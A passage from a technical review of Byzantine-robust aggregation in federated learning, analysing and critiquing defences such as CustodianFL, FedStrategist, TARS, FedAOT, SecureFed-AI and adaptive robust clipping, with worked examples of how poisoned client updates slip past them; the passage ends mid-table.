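CustodianFL has two stages, a gate that assesses the round and a filter that assesses individual clients. It does not replace averaging with another rule. Han and colleagues first posted the design in October 2023, later called it RedJasper, and presented it under its present name at a security workshop in February 2026.

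1. The gate computes the cosine similarity between each client's parameters and the last global model, and between each client's parameters and those it sent before.
2. If every similarity is at least γ, the server averages all the updates.
3. If any similarity is below γ, the filter computes each client's Euclidean distance from the last global model, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances.
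4. The server removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ and averages the rest.

In the first round, the server has no earlier model to compare with, so it runs the filter by default and uses MultiKrum to estimate a reference. To reduce computation, both stages use only the model's second-to-last layer, which has 7,936 of the 1.2 million parameters in one of the image models.

In their text, Han and colleagues describe the filter as a second check on the clients that the gate flagged as suspicious. But their pseudocode applies the filter to every client in the round, so it can remove one that passed the gate.

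With γ = 0.5, the gate judged at least 93% of rounds correctly in every setting Han and colleagues tested, and close to 100% when attackers sent random weights. How good 93% is depends on how many rounds were clean, which the 2026 paper doesn't report for its test with four attackers among ten clients. In an earlier version, they reported the same figure from a test in which one client attacked in 40% of rounds.

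According to the earlier description, 60% of rounds were clean and the gate was wrong in up to 7% of all rounds. At 7%, it would have gone off in nearly 12% of clean rounds if every error was a false alarm, or missed 17.5% of attacked rounds if every error was a missed attack. The overall error rate does not show which is closer to the truth, and the difference matters where attacks are rare. If 1% of rounds were attacked, a gate with a 12% false-alarm rate would be right in only about one alarm in 13, even if it never missed an attack, while a gate that never went off would be right in 99% of rounds.

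Geometry also limits what the gate can detect. Let w be the last global model. To bring the cosine between w and its own parameters below γ, a client must change w by a vector of length at least

‖w‖ · √(1 − γ²)

For γ = 0.5, this is 87% of the length of w. An attacker who makes a smaller change to the layer, in any direction, cannot trigger this comparison. Raising γ to 0.9 lowers the minimum to 44%, which is still a very large change for one round. The comparison with the client's previous parameters has the same limit, measured from those parameters.

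This explains why the gate works well against random weights, which are unrelated to w, and why honest clients should rarely trigger it once the model has settled. It also means the gate can miss attacks that the filter would have caught. If a client multiplies its whole parameter vector by ten, the vector moves very far from the global model but keeps the same direction, so the gate does not trigger and the filter never runs.

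### Why a "3σ rule" works best at half a standard deviation

Han and colleagues call the filter a 3σ rule, but they set λ, the number of standard deviations, to 0.5, which worked best in their test with four attackers among ten clients. With λ = 1.5 or more, the filter misses four equally distant attackers because together they raise the threshold above their own distance. With λ = 1, it could flag them, but only narrowly, so attackers somewhat closer than the others might escape, whereas λ = 0.5 leaves a wider margin.

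At this setting, the filter does not remove honest clients as long as the attack is large. The attackers raise the mean, which leaves the six honest clients about 0.8 standard deviations below it, while the filter removes only clients more than 0.5 standard deviations above it. In the test with random weights, the filter caught all 400 malicious submissions over 100 rounds and removed no honest ones.

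Other attacks gave less clear results. Han and colleagues scored the filter with a modified form of precision:

caught attackers / (caught attackers + removed honest clients + all attackers)

where each term counts submissions over the whole run. A perfect filter scores 0.5. The earlier version of the paper gives a minimum of 0.37 for λ = 0.5 across three tasks and two attacks. This could mean that the filter caught every attacker but also removed 281 of the 600 honest submissions, or that it removed no honest ones but missed about 41% of the attackers. The two failures require opposite corrections, since the first calls for a higher λ and the second for a lower one.

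The best λ also depends on the share of attackers. A single large attacker among ten clients is 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, so λ = 2 catches it, but catching four attackers requires a λ below about 1.2. Han and colleagues changed λ to 2 for a label-flipping attack by 10% of clients. They described this as a tighter boundary, although a larger λ removes fewer clients. An operator who does not know the share of attackers cannot choose between these settings, and CustodianFL is supposed to work without knowing it.

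### Honest clients after a false alarm

The filter removes a much larger share of honest clients when nobody attacks. With λ = 0.5, that share is 31% if the clients' distances follow a normal distribution.

Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on this risk. For normally distributed distances, the probability that the filter removes a given honest client is at most

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

At λ = 3, the bound is 0.15%, which would be reassuring. At their default of λ = 0.5 it is 70%.

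The three clients removed by the filter would be those furthest from the global model, which may be honest clients with unusual data. Suppose eight of ten honest clients have similar data and are at distance 1 from the global model, while two clients with different data are at distance 2. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.42, so the threshold is 1.41 and the server removes both clients at distance 2. The new global model then reflects only the other eight, which may put the two clients even further from it in the next round. At λ = 3, the threshold would be 2.46 and the server would keep all ten clients.

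The gate reduces the loss of honest updates by keeping the filter off in most clean rounds. If it raised a false alarm in 12% of clean rounds, the filter would discard about 4% of the honest updates in those rounds overall, compared with 31% if it ran all the time. This is the best argument for CustodianFL's design, because without a gate, a λ low enough to catch 40% attackers would discard too many honest updates to be practical. But the loss would fall mostly on clients with unusual data, which may also be the ones whose parameters set off the gate. A hospital with rare cases could lose far more than 4% of its updates.

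The gate can also save time when the server has to prove that it ran the defence honestly. CustodianFL produces a zero-knowledge proof for each stage, which clients can check in 3 milliseconds without seeing one another's parameters. For the small image model, the gate's proof takes 12 seconds and the filter's takes 21. In the break-even formula, d = 12, K = 21 and F = 0, since averaging has no proof of its own. A gated server therefore spends less time on proofs than one that filters every round if the alarm goes off in fewer than 43% of rounds. The limits are 45% and 41% for the two larger models, whose proofs for both stages together take 96 and 100 seconds.

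Of the three groups, only Han and colleagues tested intermittent attacks. They report minimal loss of accuracy in training runs with 10, 40, 70 or 100 attacked rounds. In further tests on two image tasks and a text task, attackers who adapted to the defence were active in 40 randomly chosen rounds out of 100, and accuracy remained high. Intermittent attacks resemble real use more closely than constant ones do, and the run with 10 attacked rounds gives the gate the most opportunity for false alarms.

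Han and colleagues report their results as accuracy curves, but not how often the gate triggered in clean rounds or how many honest clients the filter removed. They compared CustodianFL with MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and three other defences, but not with their own filter running in every round. The experiments therefore support the two stages together but do not show how much accuracy the gate adds.

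## Learning which aggregation rule to use

These three switches use an alarm, a threshold and a response that are fixed in advance, so an operator with different clients or attackers has to set all three again. A server can instead try several aggregation rules during training, measure the model's performance after each, and favour the rules that have worked best. Systems that do this differ in their measure of success and in whether they choose one rule for the whole round or a weight for each client.

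### Aggregation rules as arms of a bandit

Choosing by trial and reward is known as a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine with the best record so far and others that might be better. A common solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. In round t, it selects the arm a with the highest value of

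r̄ₐ + √(2 · ln t / nₐ)

where r̄ₐ is the average reward from that arm and nₐ is the number of times it has been tried. The second term is large for arms with few tries, so the algorithm keeps returning to them.

*Adapting Aggregation Rule for Robust Federated Learning under Dynamic Attacks* (Hu, Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to federated learning in a system called SARA. The server monitors the model's performance, judges how well the current rule is working, and adjusts it with a UCB-based algorithm. In tests on two datasets and two attack scenarios, SARA kept training robust with negligible extra computation. Haque and colleagues describe each aggregation rule in SARA as one arm, but according to SARA's abstract, the system adjusts modules within the rules. The arms may therefore be components rather than complete rules such as the median or Krum.

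A server that judges each rule by its mean reward over all past rounds reacts slowly when an attack begins. Suppose plain averaging earns a reward of 1 in a clean round and 0 in an attacked one, while a robust rule always earns 0.8. If the server has used plain averaging for 100 clean rounds, its mean reward takes 25 attacked rounds to fall to 0.8. After 1,000 clean rounds, it takes 250.

The second term in the UCB formula shortens this delay, but it also makes the server use the robust rule in some clean rounds. With these rewards, the server would do so in about 30 of the first 100 clean rounds. If an attack began after 1,000 clean rounds, the server would still use plain averaging in about 45 of the next 100 rounds.

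One remedy is to give old rewards less weight. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) uses a discounted UCB in a network without a central server, where each defending node chooses which neighbours to audit. If every reward loses 10% of its weight per round, three attacked rounds after a long clean period lower the average to 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is below 0.8. But discounting also reduces the weight of the robust rule's past rewards, so the server has to retry that rule more often.

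### FedStrategist's formula and reward

Haque and colleagues designed FedStrategist to react to the current round as well as to past rewards. It is a contextual bandit, which means that it predicts each rule's reward from measurements taken before it chooses. The three measurements, described earlier, are the variance of the update lengths, the average cosine between pairs of updates, and the length of the mean update. Together they form a vector x. The server chooses between plain averaging, the median and Krum by computing, for each rule a,

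xᵀθ̂ₐ + α · √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

and taking the rule with the highest value. This algorithm is called LinUCB. The first term is the predicted reward, a weighted sum of the three measurements. The server fits the weights θ̂ₐ to the rewards from earlier rounds in which it used rule a. Aₐ is a matrix built from the measurements in those rounds, and it makes the second term large when the server has rarely used the rule in similar conditions. The parameter α, which Haque and colleagues set to 1.5, controls how much the server explores.

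After each round, the server computes the reward

R = (Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁) − λ · C

where Acc is accuracy on a small validation set and C is a fixed cost for the rule, 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. Haque and colleagues present λ as a "risk tolerance" setting with which an operator can trade performance against security.

The median earns a higher reward than averaging only if its accuracy gain in that round is larger by at least λ × (0.4 − 0.1). For Krum, the margin is λ × (0.8 − 0.1). If the server measures accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, the margins for the four values of λ in the experiments are as follows.

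| λ | Extra accuracy the median needs in one round | Extra accuracy Krum needs in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 points | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 35 points |
| 1.0 | 30 points | 70 points |
| 2.0 | 60 points | 140 points (impossible) |

These margins are very large for a single round. In one test, plain averaging reached 39% accuracy after 50 to 75 rounds. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points per round. Even a serious attack might not justify using the median. If averaging would lower accuracy from 20% to 10% in one round and the median would hold it at 20%, then with λ = 0.5 the reward is −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15 for averaging and 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 for the median, so the server learns to prefer averaging. With a half-point advantage in accuracy, the median would get the higher reward only if λ were below 0.017, a sixth of the smallest value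 tested.

Haque and colleagues do not state the scale they used for accuracy. If they used percentage points, so that 20% counts as 20 instead of 0.20, the median needs an advantage of only 0.15 points at λ = 0.5, and the cost hardly matters. An operator who copies the published λ has to check the scale first.

### A risk setting that works in reverse

On either scale, a higher λ penalises the median and Krum more than averaging, so it should make the server average more often. Haque and colleagues write instead that a high λ makes the policy conservative, with the robust rules used more often. In their record of the choices under one attack, λ has almost no effect.

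| λ | Label in the paper | Averaging | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Risk-seeking | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | Balanced | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 1.0 | Risk-averse | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 2.0 | Highly risk-averse | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The only change is a shift of two percentage points from Krum to averaging. The paper lists these runs as 75 rounds long, but 94% of 75 is 70.5, which is not a whole number. All the percentages would correspond to whole numbers of rounds if the runs lasted 50 rounds, and the first row would then differ from the others by a single round.

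The published formula should have produced a much stronger effect. Suppose that the measurements form the same vector of length 1 in every round, that accuracy is a fraction, and that all three rules improve it equally. With α = 1.5, LinUCB would then choose averaging in about 40% of 50 rounds at λ = 0.1, 60% at λ = 0.5, 75% at λ = 1 and almost 90% at λ = 2. At low λ the server would still be exploring when training ended, because the exploration term is much larger than the differences in reward. Real measurements vary, so these are only rough predictions, but 92% averaging at λ = 0.1 is hard to reconcile with them.

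### FedStrategist's results on CIFAR-10

Haque and colleagues tested FedStrategist on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them attackers, and set λ = 0.5 throughout. In the "standard" attack, attackers multiplied their updates by a factor such as five. In the "stealth" attack, they scaled their updates to the average length of the honest ones.

| Client data and attack | Averaging | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
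|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different, standard | 20.17% | 27.38% | 10.00% | 28.73% |
| Moderately different, stealth | 39.43% | 33.25% | 21.41% | 38.82% |
| Similar, standard | 43.29% | 44.39% | 39.97% | 44.31% |

In the first test, FedStrategist was 1.35 points more accurate than the median. Haque and colleagues report accuracy in the last round and its variation over the last ten rounds, but not variation between repeated runs, so the difference could be chance. Over the last ten rounds, FedStrategist's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.34 points, compared with 5.86 for averaging, so it was probably using averaging very little by then. This is easier to explain if the reward measured accuracy in percentage points.

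In the second test, undefended averaging had the highest accuracy, which Haque and colleagues call a paradox. They argue that its model was "fundamentally compromised" and that FedStrategist's slightly lower accuracy was a trade-off for protecting the model's integrity. But at λ = 0.5, FedStrategist used averaging in 94% of rounds under this attack, so if averaging compromised the model, FedStrategist's model was compromised too. The paper also reports no measure of integrity other than accuracy.

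A simpler explanation is that the attack did little harm. In the standard attack, as Haque and colleagues describe it, the attacker scales up its honest update but keeps its direction. If the stealth attacker also keeps that direction but gives the update a normal length, it sends a nearly honest update. Averaging would then be the best rule, as it is when nobody attacks.

The same description explains the third test. When clients hold similar data, 15 honest updates plus five attackers' updates, each five times as long, add up to the equivalent of 40 honest updates. Dividing by 20 gives a step in the right direction but twice as long, so averaging scored only 1.1 points below the median. In the first test, where clients' data were very different, the attackers' updates carried 25/40 of the weight, so the model learned mostly from their data and accuracy fell much further.

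Haque and colleagues designed the third test to favour Krum, but in their results table Krum came last, 4.4 points behind the median. FedStrategist finished within 0.1 points of the median, so it did well without imitating Krum. This contradicts their text, which says that Krum was the best constant rule and that FedStrategist learned to match it.

Despite these errors, the results contain some evidence for adaptive selection. FedStrategist was never more than 0.6 points behind the best constant rule, while the median was 6.2 points behind in the second test and averaging was at least 7.2 points behind in the first. Most of FedStrategist's advantage over the median comes from the stealth test, in which the attack may have been almost harmless. The comparison also lacks SARA and a server that chooses without learning. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box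 Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studied a server that picks a robust rule at random in each round. Including such a server would show how much of a system's performance comes from learning and how much from mixing rules.

### Q-learning with client trust in TARS

Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries*, extended rule selection to take account of later rounds. Their system, TARS, gives each client a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the loss of the client's model on validation data, the cosine between that model and the global one, and the distance between them. The server smooths the scores over time, so one good round cannot restore a client's reputation. It then does the following:

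1. It forms a state s from the previous accuracy, the previous loss and the average trust score.
2. It picks a rule at random with probability ε, and otherwise the rule with the highest value Q(s, a). The probability ε shrinks toward zero during training.
3. It computes a reward, a weighted sum of the new accuracy, the average trust and the loss, with the loss counting negatively.
4. It updates the table of Q values:

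Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [R + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) estimates the total present and future reward from using rule a in state s. At each update, the server moves this estimate a fraction η of the way toward the reward R plus γ times the best value available in the next state s′. Because η is constant, older rewards count for less over time, and TARS can react faster than it would with a plain average over all past rounds.

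The trust part of the reward can affect the choice of rule only indirectly, through the state and the scores in later rounds. The server computes the trust scores from the clients' updates before it chooses a rule, so the average trust in a round is the same whichever rule it uses. The trust part is therefore less useful than Ahmed and colleagues suggest when they write that it teaches the server to avoid rules that admit untrustworthy clients.

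TARS also has little time to learn. The tests lasted 30 rounds and used ten clients, two of them attackers. The three state variables are continuous, so they must be divided into levels to fit in a table. With only three levels per variable and three rules, the table would have 81 entries, and 30 rounds can update at most 30 of them.

Ahmed and colleagues report the following accuracies, along with how often each method used the best rule for the round.

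| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Best rule used, MNIST | Best rule used, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 62.3% | 41.2% | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| Krum | 83.6% | 58.7% | 41.2% | 37.5% |
| Trimmed mean/median | 82.4% | 53.0% | 39.7% | 33.4% |
| FLTrust | 95.2% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 61.3% |
| SARA | 94.8% | 76.9% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| TARS | 97.7% | 80.5% | 93.6% | 89.8% |

The paper states that its numbers are consistent with the literature or "derived by careful synthesis of referenced figures". It does not say which numbers came from experiments and which from other papers' figures, so the table cannot establish that TARS beats SARA or FLTrust.

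The last two columns have a further problem. A constant method, which applies the same rule in every round, uses the best rule only in rounds when its own rule is best. If each round has one best rule, the percentages for the four constant methods can total at most 100%. They total 160% on MNIST and 141% on CIFAR-10, which would require frequent ties.

The 93.6% for TARS also allows only about two wrong choices in 30 rounds, too few for much exploration. If ε fell evenly from 1 to 0, half the choices would be random. With three rules, two thirds of those would be wrong, so TARS would use the best rule in at most about 67% of rounds.

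### Learning client weights instead of a rule

AdaAggRL, the defence by Wang and colleagues that checks each client's consistency with its own past, learns how much weight to give each client. The server takes four measurements per client. Three compare the client's current data, its past data and the global model's data, as reconstructed from the updates, and the fourth shows how well the reconstruction worked. In each round, a learned policy outputs four weights that add up to 1 and a cut-off between 0 and 1. The server scores each client by the weighted sum of its measurements, and drops clients whose normalised score is at or below the cut-off times the highest score.

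The server adds a strike against a client each time it drops that client and removes one each time it accepts it. It divides the client's weight by λ for each strike (this λ is unrelated to FedStrategist's), so with λ = 2, three strikes reduce the weight to an eighth of normal. The published formula doesn't then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Without that step, the global model's parameters would shrink whenever the server dropped or penalised a client, so an implementer should add it.

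Wang and colleagues trained the policy in a simulated federation, using the drop in the global model's loss as the reward. The live system therefore does not need to use rounds for exploration, provided the simulation resembles it. In tests with 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, AdaAggRL kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 74.5% and 75.8% under four attacks. One attack also used reinforcement learning, and it reduced FLTrust to 64.5% and the other four defences to 11.5% or less. They had updated the policy after that attacker adapted to an earlier version, so the result does not cover an attacker that adapts to the updated policy.

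When nobody attacked, AdaAggRL performed about as well as plain averaging on two image datasets, and slightly better on a heterogeneous version of one of them. If this held more widely, AdaAggRL would lose almost no accuracy when there was no attack, so switching to plain averaging at those times would gain nothing. *FedAA* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning to adapt clients' contributions, with fairness between clients as a second aim.

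FedAOT, which Das and Sen (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, call a meta-learning scheme, replaces trial and reward with calculus. The server starts with equal weights kᵢ and forms the global model W = Σᵢ kᵢwᵢ from the clients' models. It measures the loss L of W on validation data, computes how L would change if each weight increased slightly, and updates the weights:

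kᵢ ← kᵢ − η · ∂L/∂kᵢ

The server sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. One forward and one backward pass through the model on the validation data give the server information about every client at once.

The five clients from the introduction send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 100, so equal weights give W = 20.88. If the validation loss is ½(W − 1.1)², its derivative with respect to each client's weight is 19.78 times the value that client sent, which is 1,978 for the attacker and between 16 and 30 for the others. With η = 0.0001, the attacker's weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.003. If the clients sent the same values again, W would be 1.37. But the server changes the weights only after forming the global model, so the first poisoned round takes full effect.

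Das and Sen tested label-flipping, in which attackers replace every label with the next one in a cycle of ten. When 90% of participants were attackers, FedAOT reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST and 88.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. With 70% attackers, plain averaging fell below 2% on MNIST, much worse than guessing, probably because the model had learned the attackers' labels.

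With 20% attackers, however, the learned weights were nearly uniform, so FedAOT behaved almost like plain averaging. Plain averaging still reached 88% to 90% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at that level, compared with FedAOT's 89.5%. In these tests, the weights began to separate attackers from honest clients only when there were enough attackers to cause serious damage.

Das and Sen also recommend a softmax version for noisy conditions, but their pseudocode and text describe it differently. The pseudocode replaces each weight kᵢ with exp(kᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If the original weights lie between 0 and 1, the largest new weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest. For example, if 18 of 20 clients are attackers with weight 0 and the two honest clients have weight 0.5 each, the attackers end up with about 85% of the total weight. The version in the text avoids this problem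 by computing the weights from a separate, unbounded score kept for each client.

### Clean validation data and rounds spent exploring

FedAOT can withstand attacks by 90% of clients because the validation data, not a majority of clients, determine how much weight each client gets. The same data can also cause it to reduce the weights of honest clients. In the earlier example of five honest clients, three sent +1 and two sent −1 because they held different kinds of data. If the server's validation data resemble those of the first three, FedAOT will reduce the weights of the other two. Das and Sen leave open where the validation data should come from, but suggest public datasets, synthetic data or volunteers. They also say the method needs further testing on highly heterogeneous data.

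Validation accuracy is also noisy and, as calculated earlier, can change randomly by about one percentage point between rounds when measured on 500 examples. If two rules differ by half a point per round, the server would need to try each about 32 times before the difference in their averages reached twice its standard error. Testing three rules this way would take about 96 rounds, longer than any of FedStrategist's runs. Learning which rule is best under each kind of threat would take even longer.

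The timing of each trial also distorts the reward, because a model improves quickly at the start of training and slowly later. FedStrategist rewards the gain in accuracy, so a rule looks better if the server first tries it early. TARS rewards the level of accuracy, which favours whichever rule the server uses late in training. Including the previous accuracy in the state partly corrects for this, but multiplies the number of states the server has to learn about.

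Exploration can damage the model because clients start the next round from the result of whichever rule the server tries, even if that rule is plain averaging during an attack or Krum on very heterogeneous data. In a standard bandit problem, the learner sees the reward only for the option it chooses, but a server that holds all the updates can compute the result of every rule and test each one before adopting any of them.

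In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) take this approach with Hybrid-R. In every round, the server applies each rule to the same updates, measures the loss of each resulting model on 100 held-out examples, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Hybrid-R doesn't need a history, so it can respond to a new attack without delay. In tests with 30 clients, it lost little accuracy to attacks, even when attackers changed their method from one round to the next.

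Trying every rule took 1.33 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, while each of the three rules that Yue and colleagues timed individually took 0.25 to 0.41 seconds. A bandit that learned perfectly would have saved only about a second per round. The saving could be larger with very large models, or when cryptography makes each rule slow to compute. Using the same 100 examples in every round can lead to overfitting. Yue and colleagues suggest this is why Hybrid-R did worse under the min-max attack on CIFAR-10 than their alternative that uses no held-out data.

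### Backdoors and the reward

A backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged, so none of these rewards would penalise a rule for letting one in. Under a backdoor attack, the server would learn to choose whichever rule gives the highest clean accuracy, which is often plain averaging.

Palit (2025) tried to solve this in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* by including the backdoor's success rate in the reward. A neural network decides whether to raise, lower or keep each client's trust score, which determines the client's weight. The reward rises with accuracy and correct penalties for attackers, and falls with backdoor success and penalties for honest clients. Palit tested the system on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, 20% of them attackers, and five clients taking part in each round.

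| Round | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Detection score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 20.4% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 56.8% | 26.1% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 62.3% | 42.9% | 0.50 |

Accuracy rose steadily while the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% to 43%. The last column is the probability that the system rates a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest client, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average reward fell from 8.45 to −1.34 over the 50 rounds, so it reflected the growing problem. But the system could no longer tell attackers from honest clients, which a better reward cannot make up for.

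Such a system needs many training steps. In the published exploration schedule, the probability of a random action falls from 100% to 1% over 5,000 steps. If the network took one step per client per round, it would have taken 250 steps by round 50 and would still act at random 95% of the time. In a separate comparison, a controller that always acted at random reached 16% accuracy, while the learned one reached 61%. Palit's network must therefore have learned from many more than 250 steps, perhaps before the run began.

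This reward can also be computed only in simulation, because it requires knowing which clients are attackers and what trigger activates the backdoor. An operator could train a policy on simulated attacks and then deploy it, as Wang and colleagues did for untargeted attacks, but the training would cover only the triggers and attack methods the operator thought to simulate.

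## Mixing rules in proportion to the estimated threat

A defence that switches between rules can change abruptly in response to a tiny difference in the updates. The Essex server of Alhelou and colleagues averages if the longest parameter vector is 0.99 standard deviations above the mean length, but runs Krum if it is 1.01 above. A graded defence avoids this jump by applying several rules to the same updates and blending the results, with weights that change gradually as the threat estimate rises. SecureFed-AI, by Khudier and colleagues, works this way and scores updates with an isolation forest.

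### How SecureFed-AI sets its weights

The forest gives each client i a threat probability pᵢ between 0 and 1. The server removes clients that score above 0.8, but never more than 40% of them in one round. It then takes the mean of all the probabilities as its threat estimate R, and blends plain averaging, the trimmed mean and Krum with these weights:

w_avg = 0.6 · e^(−2R)

w_Krum = max(0, R − 0.7)

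w_trim = 1 − w_avg − w_Krum

In the experiments, honest clients scored 0.23 on average and attackers 0.92. With one attacker among four clients, R is (3 × 0.23 + 0.92) / 4, or about 0.40, and plain averaging gets 27% of the weight.

| Attackers among four clients | R | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
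| 3 | 0.75 | 13% | 82% | 5% |

At the typical honest score, averaging has only 38% of the weight, although Khudier and colleagues write that the system relies mainly on averaging in normal conditions. Averaging would have more than half the weight only if R were below 0.09. When an attacker arrives, the weight on averaging falls by only 11 percentage points.

Krum is meant as the last resort, but it gets weight only when R exceeds 0.7. If a share q of the clients are attackers with typical scores, R is 0.23 + 0.69q, so attackers must exceed 68% of clients before this happens. Krum's guarantee requires attackers to be a minority, so the guarantee cannot hold in those rounds. Khudier and colleagues say that their tests with more clients exercised Krum under its guarantee, but the typical scores rule this out.

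The trimmed mean has a problem in small groups too. The server raises the trimmed fraction β from 0.1 to 0.3 as the threat grows. Programs usually round the number of trimmed values down, so with four clients β must reach 0.25 before the rule trims anything. Once the filter removes one client, β would have to reach one third, which is above the maximum. The trimmed mean of the remaining three updates is then their plain mean, so the server is not mixing at all.

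### Why the mixture beat all its components

Khudier and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The main experiment had four clients, one of them malicious, and the share of positive reviews ranged from 20% to 80% between clients. They report these accuracies:

| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.2% | 73.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.3% | 84.1% |
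| Krum | 84.2% | 86.8% |
| SecureFed-AI | 94.2% | 91.8% |

In the first column, where there is no attack, the mixture surprisingly beats the plain mean by three points. The plain mean is then the exact average of the honest clients, and the mixture lies between it and the trimmed mean. A model between two others can be slightly better than both, but a lead this large probably has another cause.

The most likely explanation is how the clients trained. SecureFed-AI's clients use Lookahead, an optimiser that steadies training by keeping a second, slower-moving copy of the model. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Removing the tuning specific to the language model, such as its learning-rate schedule, lowered accuracy by 5.8 points to 88.4%, which is below the 91.2% that plain averaging achieved.

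Khudier and colleagues state that all methods shared the same data split, base model and number of rounds, but they don't mention the optimiser. In their main comparison, plain averaging scores 87.3% instead of 91.2%, which gives SecureFed-AI a lead of 6.9 points. If the baselines lacked both training improvements and their effects are additive, those improvements would account for 7.4 points, which is more than the lead.

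The result under attack is not much evidence about mixing either, because the filter comes first. If the filter removes the attacker, a plain average of the other clients should do nearly as well. The most informative comparison would replace the mixture with plain averaging and keep the filter and the clients' training the same. Khudier and colleagues found that removing the mixture lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but they don't name the rule that replaced it.

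### Any weight on the plain mean lets an attacker in

Suppose the filter misses an attacker, who adds a vector v to an honest update. The plain mean of n updates moves by v/n. The robust rule's result stays within some fixed distance r of the honest average, however long v is, so it can move by at most 2r. If the plain mean has weight w, the mixture therefore moves by at least

w · ‖v‖ / n − 2r · (1 − w)

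For any w above zero, this grows without limit as v gets longer. The robust part of the mixture only means the attacker must send an update roughly 1/w times as large, which is 3.7 times at w = 27%. Even at R = 1, SecureFed-AI leaves the mean about 8% of the weight, so this factor never exceeds about 12.

For example, let three honest clients send 1, while an attacker reverses its update, multiplies it by 50 and sends −50. Its threat probability is 0.79, just under the filter's limit, which makes R 0.37 and gives the plain mean 29% of the weight. The mean is −11.75. The trimmed mean, assuming that it does remove one value at each end, is 1. The server returns

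0.286 × (−11.75) + 0.714 × 1 = −2.65

The model moves in the wrong direction by more than two and a half times the length of an honest step, although the trimmed mean alone would have given exactly the right update. The combined update would point in the right direction only if the mean's weight were below 7.8%, slightly less than SecureFed-AI's minimum.

Choosing a rule at random doesn't avoid the problem. Zhao and colleagues proved that a server which draws one rule per round is robust in expectation if it has a high enough probability of drawing a rule that withstands the attack. The required probability rises with the harm the attack does through the weak rules. In this example it is 11.75 / 12.75, or 92%, and it approaches 100% as the attacker's update grows.

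The forest should easily catch an update 50 times too long, since length is one of its 11 statistics, but its reported detection rate is 96.4%. If misses were independent, an attacker active in all 30 rounds would have a 67% chance of getting through at least once. Two attackers among four clients can get through more reliably, because the 40% limit lets the server remove only one client per round. The other attacker's update remains even when the threat probability is 1. If that update is −50, the three remaining updates have a mean of −16 and a median of 1.

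Weighting clients instead of rules can close this gap. FedAOT, by Das and Sen, can lower an attacker's weight to exactly zero, but only after the first poisoned round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) also treats the clients' weights as parameters to learn during training.

### Clipping updates before mixing them

A server can limit the damage that malicious updates do to a mixture of rules by shortening long updates before combining them. The simplest method, norm-bounding, shortens any update longer than a fixed maximum τ to length τ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that any robust rule applied after a fixed limit loses its guarantee. For example, if every client sends 5 and τ is 2, the server returns 2 instead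 of 5, even though the clients agree.

The alternative that Allouah and colleagues propose, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), takes the limit from the updates themselves:

1. The server sorts the n updates by length.
2. It computes k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down, where f is the number of attackers to tolerate.
3. It shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest.

With n = 4 and f = 1, k is 1.5, which rounds down to 1. The server shortens −50 to −1, so the mean becomes 0.5 and the mixture returns 0.86 instead of −2.65. For the five clients from the introduction, who send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 100, the server shortens 100 to 1.5, and then even plain averaging gives 1.18.

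ARC's clipping limit never exceeds the length of the longest honest update if there are at most f attackers. At least f + 1 updates are at least as long as the limit, and at most f of them can come from attackers, so at least one is honest. Neither the mean nor a sensible robust rule returns a vector longer than its longest input, so no mixture of them can either.

This limits the damage in each round but does not make the mixture formally robust. In the four-client example, the honest updates are identical, so a robust rule would have to return exactly 1. The mixture returns 0.86, and the attacker can repeat the attack every round. A robust rule used without the plain mean keeps its guarantee after ARC, but its worst-case ratio of squared error to variance may grow to at most three times its original value.

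Allouah and colleagues tested ARC on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and one attacker, applying it after averaging each update with its nearest neighbours. They recorded the best accuracy reached during training under each of five attacks and reported the lowest of the five.

| Rule | Heterogeneous data, no clipping | With ARC | More heterogeneous data, no clipping | With ARC |
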